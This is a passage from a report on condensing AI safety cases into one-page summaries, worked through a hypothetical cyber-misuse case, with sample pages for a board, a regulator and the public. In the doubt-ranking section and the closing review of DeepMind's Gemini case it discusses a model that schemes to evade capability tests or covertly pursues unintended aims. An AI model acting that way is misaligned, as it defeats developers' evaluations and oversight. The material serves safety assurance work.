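The graphic is useful because it separates problems that need different remedies. Better tests can improve the evidence, but they will not correct an argument that overlooks something.

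Expert agreement is the vaguest of the four. Barrett and colleagues say it would mean that regulators or other third parties had helped develop the case and reviewed it thoroughly. Those people could still disagree with the case, so the page should give their conclusions as well as the fact that they took part.

The number is a worse problem. Barrett and colleagues accept that nobody should trust these calculations as absolute values, but they present one that way in their graphic. The rating in their example is low, and they expect the same for a realistic cyber-misuse case. If nearly every serious case gets a low rating, directors will either reject everything or learn to ignore the rating. The writer should leave the number off unless the probability is part of the claim itself.

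The ratings also don't show what the doubts are, so a director who sees "evidence: medium" can't tell whether the doubt is about detection or the drill. Barrett and colleagues allow for explanatory text beside the graphic, which would probably be more useful to the director than the graphic itself. They recommend testing such graphics in randomised trials with the intended readers and keeping the designers out of the feedback sessions, but they report no trial of their own design.

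### Words such as "likely"

Writers who distrust numbers often use phrases like "very unlikely" instead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, where officials interpreted "fair chance" differently.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to prevent this by giving its phrases fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the phrases. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them altered, and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. One group got no help, another could click to open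 the IPCC's table of meanings, and two groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

Readers interpreted the phrases as closer to the middle of the scale than intended. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% among those who saw no numbers in the text and 17% among those who did. These estimates may be somewhat too high because one of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a confusing double negative. Even so, when a safety engineer writes "very unlikely", a director may read it as a one-in-three chance.

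Printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduced the share of readers' estimates that fell outside the range the IPCC intended from 53% to 41%. A table that readers had to click a button to see helped much less. Writers should put the range next to the phrase, not in a key at the bottom of the page. Narrower ranges also led readers to give narrower estimates, so a writer can use the width of a range to show how precise the evidence is.

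The pattern extends beyond one American university. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% interpreted the phrases as the IPCC did, and 40% did when the phrases came with numbers.

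One remedy is to define probability words the way people ordinarily use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) developed scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Budescu reports that cut-offs derived from American answers matched about 40% of British and Australian readings, against 26% for the IPCC's own cut-offs, so most readings still fell outside the intended range.

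It may be simpler to state confidence in numbers alone. Mandel and Irwin (2023), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared probabilities given in words, in numbers and in both in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers did better than words, and adding words to the numbers didn't help further.

A more basic objection to using the IPCC's scale in safety cases is that its lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability below 1%. A page that uses the phrase therefore hides the same differences between small probabilities as one that says only "below 1%".

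Confidence labels such as "high" or "moderate" can be ambiguous. US intelligence agencies have used them for years, but the National Intelligence University (2024) concluded that repeated revisions of the guidance had failed to define them clearly. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, argue that "confidence" covers at least three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate.

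A board needs to know whether a test could settle a doubt, because that affects whether it should wait before deciding. If the doubt is about how managers would behave in a shutdown, and a realistic exercise next month could settle it, the board has a good reason to wait. Waiting won't help if experts disagree about how quickly anyone could detect an unknown kind of attack and no available test would settle the matter. "Moderate confidence" could describe either situation. "A full exercise on 12 May may change this conclusion" is much more useful and still short.

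### Listing the doubts

A short list of doubts avoids the arithmetic and shows the board what to ask about. For the 7-day claim, the list would contain D1 and D2, in words a director can understand, and what the developer is doing about each.

"Unresolved doubts" would be an accurate heading for D1 and D2. Barrett and colleagues estimate, for illustration, that D1 has a 75% chance of proving correct and D2 a 65% chance. Bloomfield and Rushby let a team accept a residual doubt only if the risk it poses is small enough, and the team must eliminate or reduce anything more serious. The heading "residual doubts" would therefore suggest that somebody had examined the risks and found them tolerable.

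Even an accepted doubt may be hard to assess. Barrett and colleagues point out that accepting D1 would require an estimate of the harm from an attack that goes unnoticed for more than a day, but nobody can say much about the harm from a kind of attack nobody has imagined. The writer should note this in the list, because a board may reasonably treat an unknown risk differently from one measured as moderate.

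The summary should state how many minor doubts remain. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a team that checks its code with software might tolerate 10 warnings it could not resolve, but not 100. A line such as "and 14 minor doubts, which the reviewers judged tolerable together" takes up little space and keeps readers from overlooking a large number of small problems.

A list of doubts can also make a well-supported system look worse than a poorly examined one, because careful teams find more doubts. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that if experts are too hesitant, other people's overstated claims may displace theirs. The list should therefore appear beside the claimed risk and the main evidence.

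### Stating the harm, the safety or both

A summary can state the same risk as a 10% chance of harm or a 90% chance of no harm. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating the chance of harm, because positive wording may make people more willing to take risks. They cite medical research in which patients were more likely to accept a drug when they read the chance of having no side effects. This is sensible advice for a developer seeking approval, who will usually be tempted to reassure the reader.

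Negative wording also influences readers, though. In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between two treatments for lung cancer. Out of 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the treatment and 34 were alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 survived the treatment but only 22 were alive after five years. Respondents chose radiation 18% of the time when the results were given as numbers of survivors and 44% of the time when the same results were given as numbers of deaths. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

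Presenting the results as deaths seems to have drawn attention to the ten people who died during or soon after surgery, and so made respondents more likely to choose radiation, which had fewer long-term survivors. Some people might have good reasons to choose radiation, but the wording should not determine their choice. A board can face a similar decision between a new system and an old one that is also dangerous. If the page describes risk in terms of harm for the new system but not for the old one, the wording favours keeping the old one.

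The alternative is to give both versions: "In 1,000 years of operation, we would expect serious harm in 8 of those years and none in the other 992." Katrina Armstrong and colleagues (2002) tested something similar on people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia, using graphs about preventive surgery. Those who saw both survival and mortality curves understood the information better than those who saw only mortality curves. They were also more likely to choose the surgery, so adding the positive version can change decisions too.

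When a disaster is rare, the number of safe outcomes is always far larger than the number of harmful ones, so 992 safe outcomes out of 1,000 sounds excellent even if the board's limit is 5 harmful ones. The writer should put the harm first and the limit next to it, as in "serious harm in 8 out of 1,000, against a limit of 5; no serious harm in the other 992". The writer should also state the chance that the argument is wrong. "We are 95% confident in this argument" sounds like praise, but a director will read it differently if the sentence continues "so there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is wrong".

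## How to condense the argument, with a worked example

Nick Chozos and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard wrote a guide to this task for the CAE notation, *Summarising and communication*. It is Mini-guide 6 in the DECLARE guidance, which *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) dates to August 2024 and attributes to CINIF, a research forum for Britain's nuclear industry. Barrett and colleagues cite the guide when they advise writers of a "safety-case on a page" to keep it true to the original argument while emphasising the parts that matter most to the reader.

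These two aims conflict, because giving one part of the argument more room on a single page means shortening or removing another. Two questions that Bloomfield (2024) put to a conference panel help the writer decide what to cut: "How confident am I in the claim being made?" and "What is the impact on the decision?" If removing part of the argument would change neither answer for this reader, the writer can safely remove it.

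Engineers have several ways of shortening an argument diagram, and each tends to hide something different.

### Cutting the tree at a chosen level

The simplest method is to keep every level of the argument down to a chosen depth and replace the rest with references to the full case. In the cyber-misuse case, cutting after two levels leaves only the top-level claim and its two sub-claims, on conventional and novel attacks. Cutting after four levels also keeps the three steps of the response plan, which allow 1 day to detect an attack, 5 days to update the safety case and 1 day to take the model offline.

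This preserves the shape of the argument, but even the lower cut leaves out both doubts about the plan, D1 (slow detection) and D2 (reluctance to shut down). Both are one level below the three steps, so a one-page summary can set out the whole schedule without mentioning either one.

Keeping only the top levels of the argument also tends to keep its least certain statements. As the 17% calculation showed, a claim that needs all of its sub-claims to be true can be much less probable than any of them. Claim C7.1, that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks, is far down in the argument but is one of the most certain statements in the case. Barrett and colleagues would give it a probability of 1, because it follows directly from the recorded result. A summary of only the top levels omits it and keeps the much broader claim that the model would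 not help conventional attackers "in any realistic setting".

Words can also change meaning between the lower and upper levels of the argument. Barrett and colleagues warn in a checklist that "uplift", the help a model gives to an attacker, may have a stricter meaning high in the tree than lower down. Someone reading the full case could notice the change, but someone reading only the top levels would assume that the tests had measured uplift in the strict sense.

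The information lost in a cut depends on the kind of step removed. Stroud lists the five kinds of step that CAE uses to build arguments. The table shows what a reader loses if the summary keeps only the upper claim. The examples for concretion and calculation are invented.

| Step | What it does | What the reader loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Whether the parts cover everything | The 7-day claim assumes no delay between the three steps |
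| Substitution | Swaps a claim for one about something equivalent | The fact that the evidence concerns something else | Losses from past attacks stand in for losses from AI-enabled ones |
| Concretion | Gives a term a more precise meaning | The definition | "Unacceptable" means more than a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion |
| Calculation or proof | Computes or proves a value | The formula and its inputs | Expected yearly losses, from the number and cost of attacks |
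| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | How good and how relevant the evidence is | A successful drill supports the claim about a real shutdown |

Substitution probably needs the most care, because the upper claim reads as if somebody had measured its subject directly. A writer who removes a substitution step should still mention the proxy, for example by writing "judging from past attacks".

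Two changes make the method much safer. First, the writer should mark as unsupported every claim kept in the summary that has an unresolved doubt below it. Second, the writer can keep more levels of the argument in branches with serious doubts and fewer in branches where reviewers found none.

### Folding a branch into one box

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Iain Whiteside developed a stricter method in *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (2013). They extended GSN with boxes that a reader can open and close, and built the method into AdvoCATE, a software tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. A closed box can take one of three forms:

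- *Folded evidence* replaces a finished piece of argument with what looks like a single item of evidence.
- A *folded strategy* replaces several linked steps with one, and leaves the goals above and below them visible.
- A *folded goal* replaces a chain of related goals with one.

Above all, the diagram must still be a proper GSN argument after the fold. The hidden part must have a single point of entry, and the closed box may connect only to what an ordinary box of its type could connect to. Folded evidence therefore can't have unfinished goals below it, because nothing can go below evidence in GSN. One fold may sit inside another, but two folds may not partly overlap, because closing one would then split the other.

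These rules prevent a writer from collapsing a branch that is incomplete, but not one that makes a bad argument, because they govern the form of the diagram and not the truth of its contents. The 7-day branch has an item of evidence under each step, so if the diagram left out D1 and D2, the branch would look complete and a writer could collapse it into a circle labelled "Evidence of response within 7 days". A reader would then mistake an argument with two serious doubts for a test result.

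Readers can open the circle in software but not on paper, so its printed label has to indicate what is inside. A better label would be "Response within 7 days: 3 steps, 4 side-claims, 2 unresolved doubts". The writer should also not fold any branch with an unresolved doubt into evidence, even if the diagram would allow it.

### Modules and their interfaces

Large safety cases often have several authors, each responsible for a separate argument, known in GSN as a module. Each module has an interface, which lists the goals that other modules may rely on, and a separate contract can record how one module's goals meet the needs of another. A writer can build a summary from the interfaces and contracts alone.

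The 7-day claim might depend on three modules, in which the monitoring, safety-case and operations teams each commit to finishing their own step on time. A summary of the interfaces shows what each team has committed to, which helps a regulator decide whom to question.

The danger is that the modules may share dependencies that their interfaces don't show. If all three teams depend on the same budget, one cut could delay every step. The interfaces also wouldn't show that the steps use up all 7 days.

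The same number can also mean different things in different interfaces. For example, "detection within 1 day" might be measured from the first suspicious alert by the monitoring team, but from the start of the attack in the safety case. An interface should define when the clock starts and stops, how much slack there is, and which resources the team shares with others. Someone also has to own the side-claim that connects the modules, which here is that no time passes between one step and the next. Otherwise the summary will list three promises, but nobody will be responsible for the total time.

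### Queries that build a view for one reader

A writer can also use a software tool to extract every part of the case that concerns a particular reader, instead of choosing a level or a branch. *Querying Safety Cases* (Denney, Naylor and Pai, 2014) proposes such a method and tries it on part of the safety argument for an unmanned aircraft at NASA Ames. The case's developers first label its elements with information such as the hazard, the type of requirement or the part of the system. A query then combines these labels with the structure of the diagram, and the tool displays the matching elements as a view.

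An engineer on call might query the case for every claim labelled "shutdown", together with its evidence and side-claims. In the cyber-misuse case, the query would return the claim that the model can go offline within a day, the drill, and the side-claim that the drill was representative. The engineer would get material from anywhere in the case without knowing its layout.

But if somebody had labelled D2 "management" instead of "shutdown", the query would miss it, and the view would look just as complete. A bad cut is easier to notice because the reader can see where the tree stops.

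Writers can reduce this risk by running a second query that returns every unresolved doubt in the case, whatever its label, and comparing the two results. They should then add the missing doubts or note how many the view leaves out. Printing the query in plain words also helps, for example "This page covers claims about shutdown only".

### Listing the theories

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a different approach, which is to summarise a case by its theories, or standard pieces of argument. Because the reader can already trust an approved theory, the summary can name it and use the space to explain how it applies to this system.

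Stroud's slides include a document that works this way, the certificate from the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test. It fits on one page and gives the result, the mileage, the date, the expiry date, and a test number, with no argument that the car is safe. In Stroud's example, the car passed in 2026 with two "advisories", a nail in one tyre and a cracked lamp unit, which the owner should monitor and repair if necessary. The certificate can be this short because every garage performs the same published test, so "Pass" means the same thing whoever wrote it.

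AI developers have few tests of that kind. Barrett and colleagues give an example of what a theory might cover in the cyber-misuse case. The developer has evidence that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the 7 days after its detection, and concludes that a novel attack using AI would not cause more than $1 billion of harm over 7 days. The theory would have to justify treating past attacks as a guide to AI-enabled ones. Industry committees might eventually standardise such theories and the evidence they require. For now, a list of them would be useful mostly for showing a board how much of the argument lacks an approved method.

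A list of theories can hide a mistake in applying one, and there seems to be such a mistake here. The evidence counts losses from the moment of *detection*, but the developer's 7 days start when the attack does, because they include the day allowed for detecting it. Any losses before detection are therefore missing from the evidence. If attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, as D1 suggests, those could be most of the losses. "Past attacks are a reliable guide" would describe the theory fairly but would not reveal the problem. Barrett and colleagues require the main case to show both that a theory is appropriate and that the developer has applied it soundly. A summary also needs a few words on whether the theory was applied soundly.

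Anyone who finds a gap like this while condensing a case should report it to the case's owners before including it in any summary. In the worked example below, the owners have added the gap to the case as a new doubt, D3.

### Choosing which doubts to show

Real safety cases have far more doubts than fit on a page, so the writer has to rank them. Figures from Barrett and colleagues show that probability alone is a poor guide. They estimated how likely each of the eight doubts in the original cyber-misuse template was to prove correct. Instead of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each copy played a role, such as economist or policy analyst, and gave a probability. The copies then saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own, for up to five rounds.

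Seven of the eight doubts scored between 62% and 73%, but the results for a single doubt typically varied by 4 to 7 points from one run to the next, so these estimates can't support a ranking of the seven. The eighth doubt, that the model might scheme and so get round the fine-tuning meant to bring out its abilities, scored 19%. It belongs on the board's one-page summary, even though a writer who selected doubts by probability alone would drop it first. If the doubt were correct, the developer could not trust the low test scores on which the claim about conventional attacks depends, and a 19% chance of that is high enough to report.

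Barrett and colleagues rank doubts with a formula that uses more than probability:

score = (probability + impact) / effort

Impact is how much confidence in the claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt, and effort is the work needed to settle it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the three can also have a weight, but the example sets all the weights to 1. From the present 0.17, refuting D1 adds 0.08 and refuting D2 adds 0.03, so the scores are:

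D1: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38

D2: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

The formula is for deciding which doubt to investigate first, and it would be a mistake to use it to choose what to print. Effort matters to the team doing the work but has no bearing on how much a board needs to know about a doubt. If D2 were easy to settle, with an effort of 0.2, its score would rise to 3.4 and overtake D1's, although neither doubt had become more or less serious. Similarly, the hardest doubts to settle would tend to be left off the page. With equal weights, the score also depends mostly on probability because the impacts are so small. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

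Their measure of impact has a problem of its own for this purpose, because it counts only what the claim would gain if the doubt were wrong. A board is more concerned with what happens if the doubt is right. Suppose that, if D1 is right, the chance of detecting every novel attack within a day is only 10%, and that, if D2 is right, the chance of a shutdown within a day is 30%. These two figures are invented. With the other inputs unchanged, confidence in the 7-day claim would be:

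| Doubt | If the team refutes it | If it is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: attacks may go unnoticed for weeks | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| D2: managers may resist a shutdown | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

On this measure, D2 is more than half as important as D1, although it looked almost negligible when refuting it added only 0.03. If either doubt were right, the claim would have almost no support.

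The same exercise reveals that the original inputs don't fit together very well. Barrett and colleagues give D1 a 75% chance of being right, and put confidence in the detection step at 0.6 now and at 0.85 if the team refutes D1. If the 0.6 already takes account of D1, then

0.6 = (0.25 × 0.85) + (0.75 × x)

where x is the confidence in detection if D1 is right. This gives x = 0.52. In other words, the developer would still have an even chance of catching *every* novel attack within a day, in a world where such attacks are known to escape notice for weeks. That is hard to believe. If x were close to zero, confidence in detection today would be about 0.21 instead of 0.6. Or perhaps the 0.6 takes no account of D1, since Barrett and colleagues label it a baseline without defeaters. In that case it's unclear why refuting D1 should raise it at all, and they leave open whether dealing with a doubt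 should do more than restore the original confidence. The mismatch suggests that a team should work out both outcomes for each doubt before it uses either to decide what a reader sees.

Most teams will not have usable numbers. They can still take each doubt in turn, assume it is right, and follow the consequences up the tree to the top-level claim. If the reader would then decide differently, the doubt belongs in the summary. Doubts about a reasoning step deserve particular attention, because better evidence can't fix a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Barrett and colleagues rank these doubts above all others.

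Related doubts can share a line. D1 and D3, the gap in the loss figures, are much worse together than apart, because a long delay in detection also means a long period of uncounted losses. A writer who ranked them separately might include only one.

The argument considers only financial harm, a doubt that Barrett and colleagues also mention but leave out of their diagram. An attack on a hospital could kill people at a cost far below $1 billion. This doubt is D4 in the worked example.

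### Trace references

A trace reference takes the reader from a sentence in the summary to the part of the full case that supports it. The IPCC has used such references for years, on a larger scale than most safety cases require. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change runs to more than 2,000 pages, and the Summary for Policymakers to about 30. Paragraphs in the summary end with the supporting section numbers in curly brackets. One paragraph, for example, gives a best estimate of 1.07°C for human-caused warming by 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. Its references point to several chapters, including the one on human influence, which explains how scientists arrived at the estimate.

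The references are useful to the writers too. Government delegates approve the summary line by line, and the scientists who wrote the chapters attend to check that the new wording still agrees with the chapters. If the approved summary uses a term or a number differently from a chapter, the IPCC publishes a list of corrections to the chapter. Without section numbers, it would be very hard to know which passages to compare.

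References of this kind point only from the summary to the report, so they can't lead a reader to something the summary leaves out. In 2014, delegates approving another IPCC summary, on ways to reduce emissions, removed figures that grouped countries by income. The remaining sentences still had their references, but none pointed to the missing figures. Anyone writing a safety summary should therefore also keep a list of every unresolved doubt in the full case, noting where each one appears on the page or why it was left out. The list doesn't have to be on the page.

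A good reference is also precise enough to identify a single claim in a single version, as "C2.2.1.1, issue 4" does. "See the safety case" is no help if the case has 3,000 pages. A reference should lead to the doubts about a claim as well as the evidence for it, because a reader who finds only a successful drill will be reassured without learning of the doubts. Members of the public often can't open the full case, so the writers can refer them to a published version or name an independent reviewer who has read the original.

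### One source for every version

A board, a regulator and the public may each get a different page, and every page has to change when the case does. If different people edit the pages separately, one will eventually describe a doubt as unresolved while another omits it. Producing all the pages from one controlled copy of the case is safer.

Software can help with this. Adelard (2021) advertises a tool that stores the structured argument in one place and uses templates to produce Word or web reports for different stakeholders. The company says it saves time on custom reports and gets information to assessors faster, but for summaries the greater benefit is probably consistency.

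The team would record each important fact once, with a version number and an owner. One entry might be "D2: unresolved", and another "shutdown limit: 1 day". Each page would draw on these entries, but a person would still choose the wording and order to suit its reader. If a realistic exercise settled D2, the owner would update the entry and the software would flag every sentence that depended on it.

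Someone would still have to rewrite text assembled automatically from the boxes of a diagram, because it can be accurate but unreadable, and it gives a trivial claim as much space as a vital one. With a single source, an error in one entry will also appear on every page, but that is worth accepting because one correction fixes every page.

An issue number on a paper copy, like the one on AWE's posters, helps only a reader who knows which issue is the latest. The MOT certificate in Stroud's slides has an expiry date and directs readers to an official website where they can check that the certificate is genuine. A one-page safety case could include a link to the latest version.

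### Three pages from the same case

The pages below condense the novel-attack branch of the cyber-misuse case for three readers. They are based on the hypothetical case by Barrett and colleagues, with doubts D3 and D4 added, and don't describe a real model. The issue numbers and the developer's voice are invented. All three pages use an uneven cut, which removes the branch on conventional attacks and goes down to the individual doubts about novel attacks.

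> **ILLUSTRATION: PAGE FOR THE BOARD**
>
> **Novel cyberattacks: should we release the model?**
>
> The safety case does not yet support release. It relies on our detecting a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within 7 days, and we have not shown that we can (C2.2.1).
>
> *Detection could take weeks.* Our plan allows 1 day, but novel attacks carried out without AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks (D1). We could reduce the model's ability to create such attacks and test it again.
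>
> *We might delay a shutdown.* Our plan allows 1 day, and a drill succeeded. But decision-makers have failed to follow shutdown protocols under pressure to keep a system online (D2). We could give an independent authority oversight of the decision.
>
> *The plan has no slack.* Updating the safety case takes up the other 5 days (W2.2.1).
>
> *Losses could exceed our estimate.* Judging from past attacks, we put them at no more than $1 billion in 7 days (C2.2.3). This leaves out losses before detection (D3) and all harm other than money (D4).
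>
> Your options are to refuse release, or to postpone the decision while we make these changes and reassess the case. Approving release now would mean going ahead without a supported safety case.
>
> This page applies only while the model runs on our own servers. A separate page covers conventional attacks. *Safety case issue 4, page issue 4.1.*

> **ILLUSTRATION: PAGE FOR THE REGULATOR**
>
> **Novel cyberattacks: status of claim C2.2 and where to find the evidence**
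>
> C2.2 (no risk of novel cyberattacks) is unsupported because of four unresolved doubts. The top-level claim, C1.1, is therefore unsupported too.
>
> *C2.2.1: at most 7 days to detect a novel attack and take the model offline*
>
> - Detection within 1 day (C2.2.1.1; evidence E2.2.1.1). Unresolved: novel attacks without AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks (D1).
> - Safety case updated within 5 days (C2.2.1.2; evidence E2.2.1.2). No doubt recorded.
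> - Model offline within 1 day (C2.2.1.3). A test of the emergency protocol succeeded (E2.2.1.3). Unresolved: decision-makers have failed to follow shutdown protocols under pressure to keep a system online (D2), so the test may not represent real conditions (W2.2.1.3).
> - No delay between steps (W2.2.1). The three limits add up to 7 days, which leaves no slack.
>
> *C2.2.3: at most $1 billion of harm in 7 days*
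>
> - The claim rests on losses from past novel attacks in the 7 days after detection, and on the assumption that AI-enabled attacks would be similar (W2.2.3). Unresolved: the evidence omits losses before detection (D3) and all harm other than money (D4).
>
> Scope: the model runs on the developer's own servers. For conventional attacks, see C2.1. *Safety case issue 4, page issue 4.1.*

> **ILLUSTRATION: PAGE FOR THE PUBLIC**
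>
> **Could this model help someone create a new kind of cyberattack?**
>
> We can't rule it out, because nobody can test for an attack that no one has thought of. If it happened, we would aim to take the model offline within 7 days of the start of the attack. We have not shown that we could.
>
> There are two main reasons. New kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for many weeks, even without AI. And people in charge have failed to follow shutdown plans because they were under pressure to keep a system running. Our own practice shutdown worked, but a real one might not go as well.
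>
> Judging from past attacks, we think the losses would be no more than $1 billion in 7 days. That leaves out losses before anyone notices the attack, and it counts only money. It does not include deaths, injuries or the loss of essential services. Our safety case has no estimate of who would bear the losses.
>
> All of this applies only while the model runs on our own computers. If we let people download it, we could not take it back.
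>
> We have not decided whether to release the model. We have left out the details of how we watch for attacks, because attackers could use them to avoid being noticed. *Safety case issue 4, page issue 4.1.*

Every page includes the following facts, which the writer may rephrase for any of the three readers but may not drop or soften. The developer has not shown that it can meet the 7-day limit. Attacks may go unnoticed for weeks, and managers may not obey the shutdown plan. The $1 billion figure comes from past attacks and leaves out earlier losses and non-financial harm. The argument applies only to a model on the developer's own servers.

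The status of the 7-day claim needs careful rephrasing for each audience. The regulator reads that C2.2 is "unsupported", a term with a fixed meaning in Assurance 2.0. The board reads "we have not shown that we can", and the public reads "we have not shown that we could". "We cannot do it" would overstate the problem, since the doubts may prove wrong, and "we are working to confirm it" would understate it by suggesting that only a formality remains.

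What changes is mostly what each reader can do with the information:

| | Board | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with | Whether the case supports release | Which claims are unsupported | Whether the danger is real |
| Only on this page | Possible remedies and the board's options | Evidence, side-claims and the step with no recorded doubt | What the developer withheld, and who might bear the losses |
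| The 7-day plan | Three steps, no slack | Three steps, no slack, with claim numbers | The 7-day total |
| References | Main claims and doubts | Every claim, doubt and item of evidence | Issue number only |

Barrett and colleagues describe an executive's choice as whether to approve deployment. The board's page also offers postponement, because the doubts might be resolved and a board that sees only two options may reject a system it could have made safe. The public's page has no claim numbers, but the writers should keep a copy that does, so that each sentence can still be checked. The public's page includes a line about who would bear the losses because a member of the public would want to know. The case doesn't cover this, and the writers have to state that on the page until the owners of the case supply an answer.

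Adding this sentence to any of the three would mislead the reader: "Once we detect a new kind of attack, we will have the model offline within a week." A week seems cautious because the plan allows only 6 days after detection, 5 to update the safety case and 1 to shut down. But the safety case counts from the beginning of the attack, so the sentence leaves out the weeks in which nobody notices the attack and makes D1 seem not to apply. "We will" also presents a plan as a certainty and ignores D2. A faithful version is longer and much less reassuring: "Our plan allows 6 days to take the model offline after we detect an attack, but detection could take weeks, and we might delay the shutdown."

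## How to check a summary against the full case

An organisation can check a one-page safety case in four ways. It can ask someone who has read the full case to review the page, ask a colleague to argue against the case in writing, test the page on readers, or use software. To compare the methods, suppose the board's page from the cyber-misuse case has these faults:

- *Swapped figures.* The page allows 5 days for detecting an attack and 1 day for updating the safety case, the reverse of the real plan.
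- *Missing doubt.* It leaves out D2, the doubt that managers would obey the shutdown plan.
- *Buried caveat.* It mentions D1, the doubt about slow detection, only in a footnote.
- *Gap in the case.* Neither the page nor the safety case considers that a thief could copy the model and run it where the developer can't switch it off.

The table gives a judgement, not a measurement, of which methods would catch each fault.

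| Fault | Reviewer | Dissenter | Test readers | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped figures | Yes | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Missing doubt | Yes | Yes, if the board sees the dissent | Yes, if some of them learn what the full case contains | Yes, if the case records the doubt |
| Buried caveat | Sometimes | Unlikely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Gap in the case | Only by looking beyond the case | Has the best chance | No | Sometimes |

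### Review by someone who has read the case

Under the Ministry of Defence's procedure, a project's safety committee, including any independent safety auditor, reviews every safety case report that supports a key milestone. Members agree the report if they are satisfied that it "fairly represents" the project's current safety status. ASEMS requires the report to include their observations and recommendations when it goes to the person who authorises it.

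Anyone who decides not to follow independent advice must justify the decision in writing, with clear evidence. If advisers keep raising a safety concern and the project keeps discounting it, a senior safety official has to endorse the justification.

The signature is the weak point because people who agree a report vouch for it only within the scope of their own knowledge, so someone who has read very little can sign in good faith. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod work without reading any of the reports. A simple remedy is to print, next to the signature, what the reviewer has and hasn't read, for example "Read in full: C2.2 and its evidence, issue 4. Not read: C2.1."

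Even conscientious reviewers can run out of time or energy before they reach the argument. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It also cites Tim Kelly's warning that reviewers who have to find the argument in such material may end up checking how the case is presented instead of whether it holds.

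A reviewer who reads the summary before the full case learns what its writer thought important, and may then overlook what the writer overlooked. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers of a whole safety case decide which parts are weakest before they look at the developer's own assessment. It also suggests that reviewers work alone before they compare notes, to avoid group-think.

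The same approach works for a one-page summary. The reviewer reads the case, lists the doubts and conditions the board needs to know about, and only then reads the summary. The reviewer can find the missing doubt by comparing the summary with the list, and the swapped figures by following each sentence's trace reference back to the case.

Reviewers also have to decide which simplifications to allow. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is not strictly true but is true enough for the purpose. On the board's page, updating the safety case "takes up the other 5 days", although 5 days is the limit and the work might take less. That is close enough for a board deciding whether to release the model, but an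 engineer planning a shutdown would need to know that 5 days is a limit.

A reviewer who has just spent a week with the full case is more likely to let through a caveat buried in a footnote than any other fault. They already know what the footnote means and which claim it weakens, so they will struggle to judge whether a newcomer would notice it.

### What a review of the case itself can add

The review by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues shows how much you can miss by only comparing a one-page summary with the full case. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and used test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least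 one of the two.

The six reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. A one-page summary could include the claim that "the model lacks the stealth needed to cause severe harm" and match the safety case exactly, so someone who compared only those two documents would approve the summary despite this weak support.

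The reviewers also looked for counter-examples. One premise of the DeepMind case is that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues point to two accidents, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty software update by the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

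They then wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. In one, they object to the reliance on test results, and in another, to the reliance on human oversight. In the third, they argue that tests of a product can't be enough without evidence about the organisation that built it and how that organisation works. Writing counter-cases could expose the gap about theft in the cyber-misuse case, because reviewers start from a possible harm and work out how it could happen, whether or not the developer has thought of it.

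The review took about four person-months and covered one round of comments. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. Some of the material they found missing may exist inside the company. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind. METR, an independent evaluator, has done comparable work on Anthropic's risk reports.

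Few organisations could spend four person-months on a review every time someone edits a page. They could commission a review this thorough for each major version of the safety case, and a much shorter comparison whenever a page changes.

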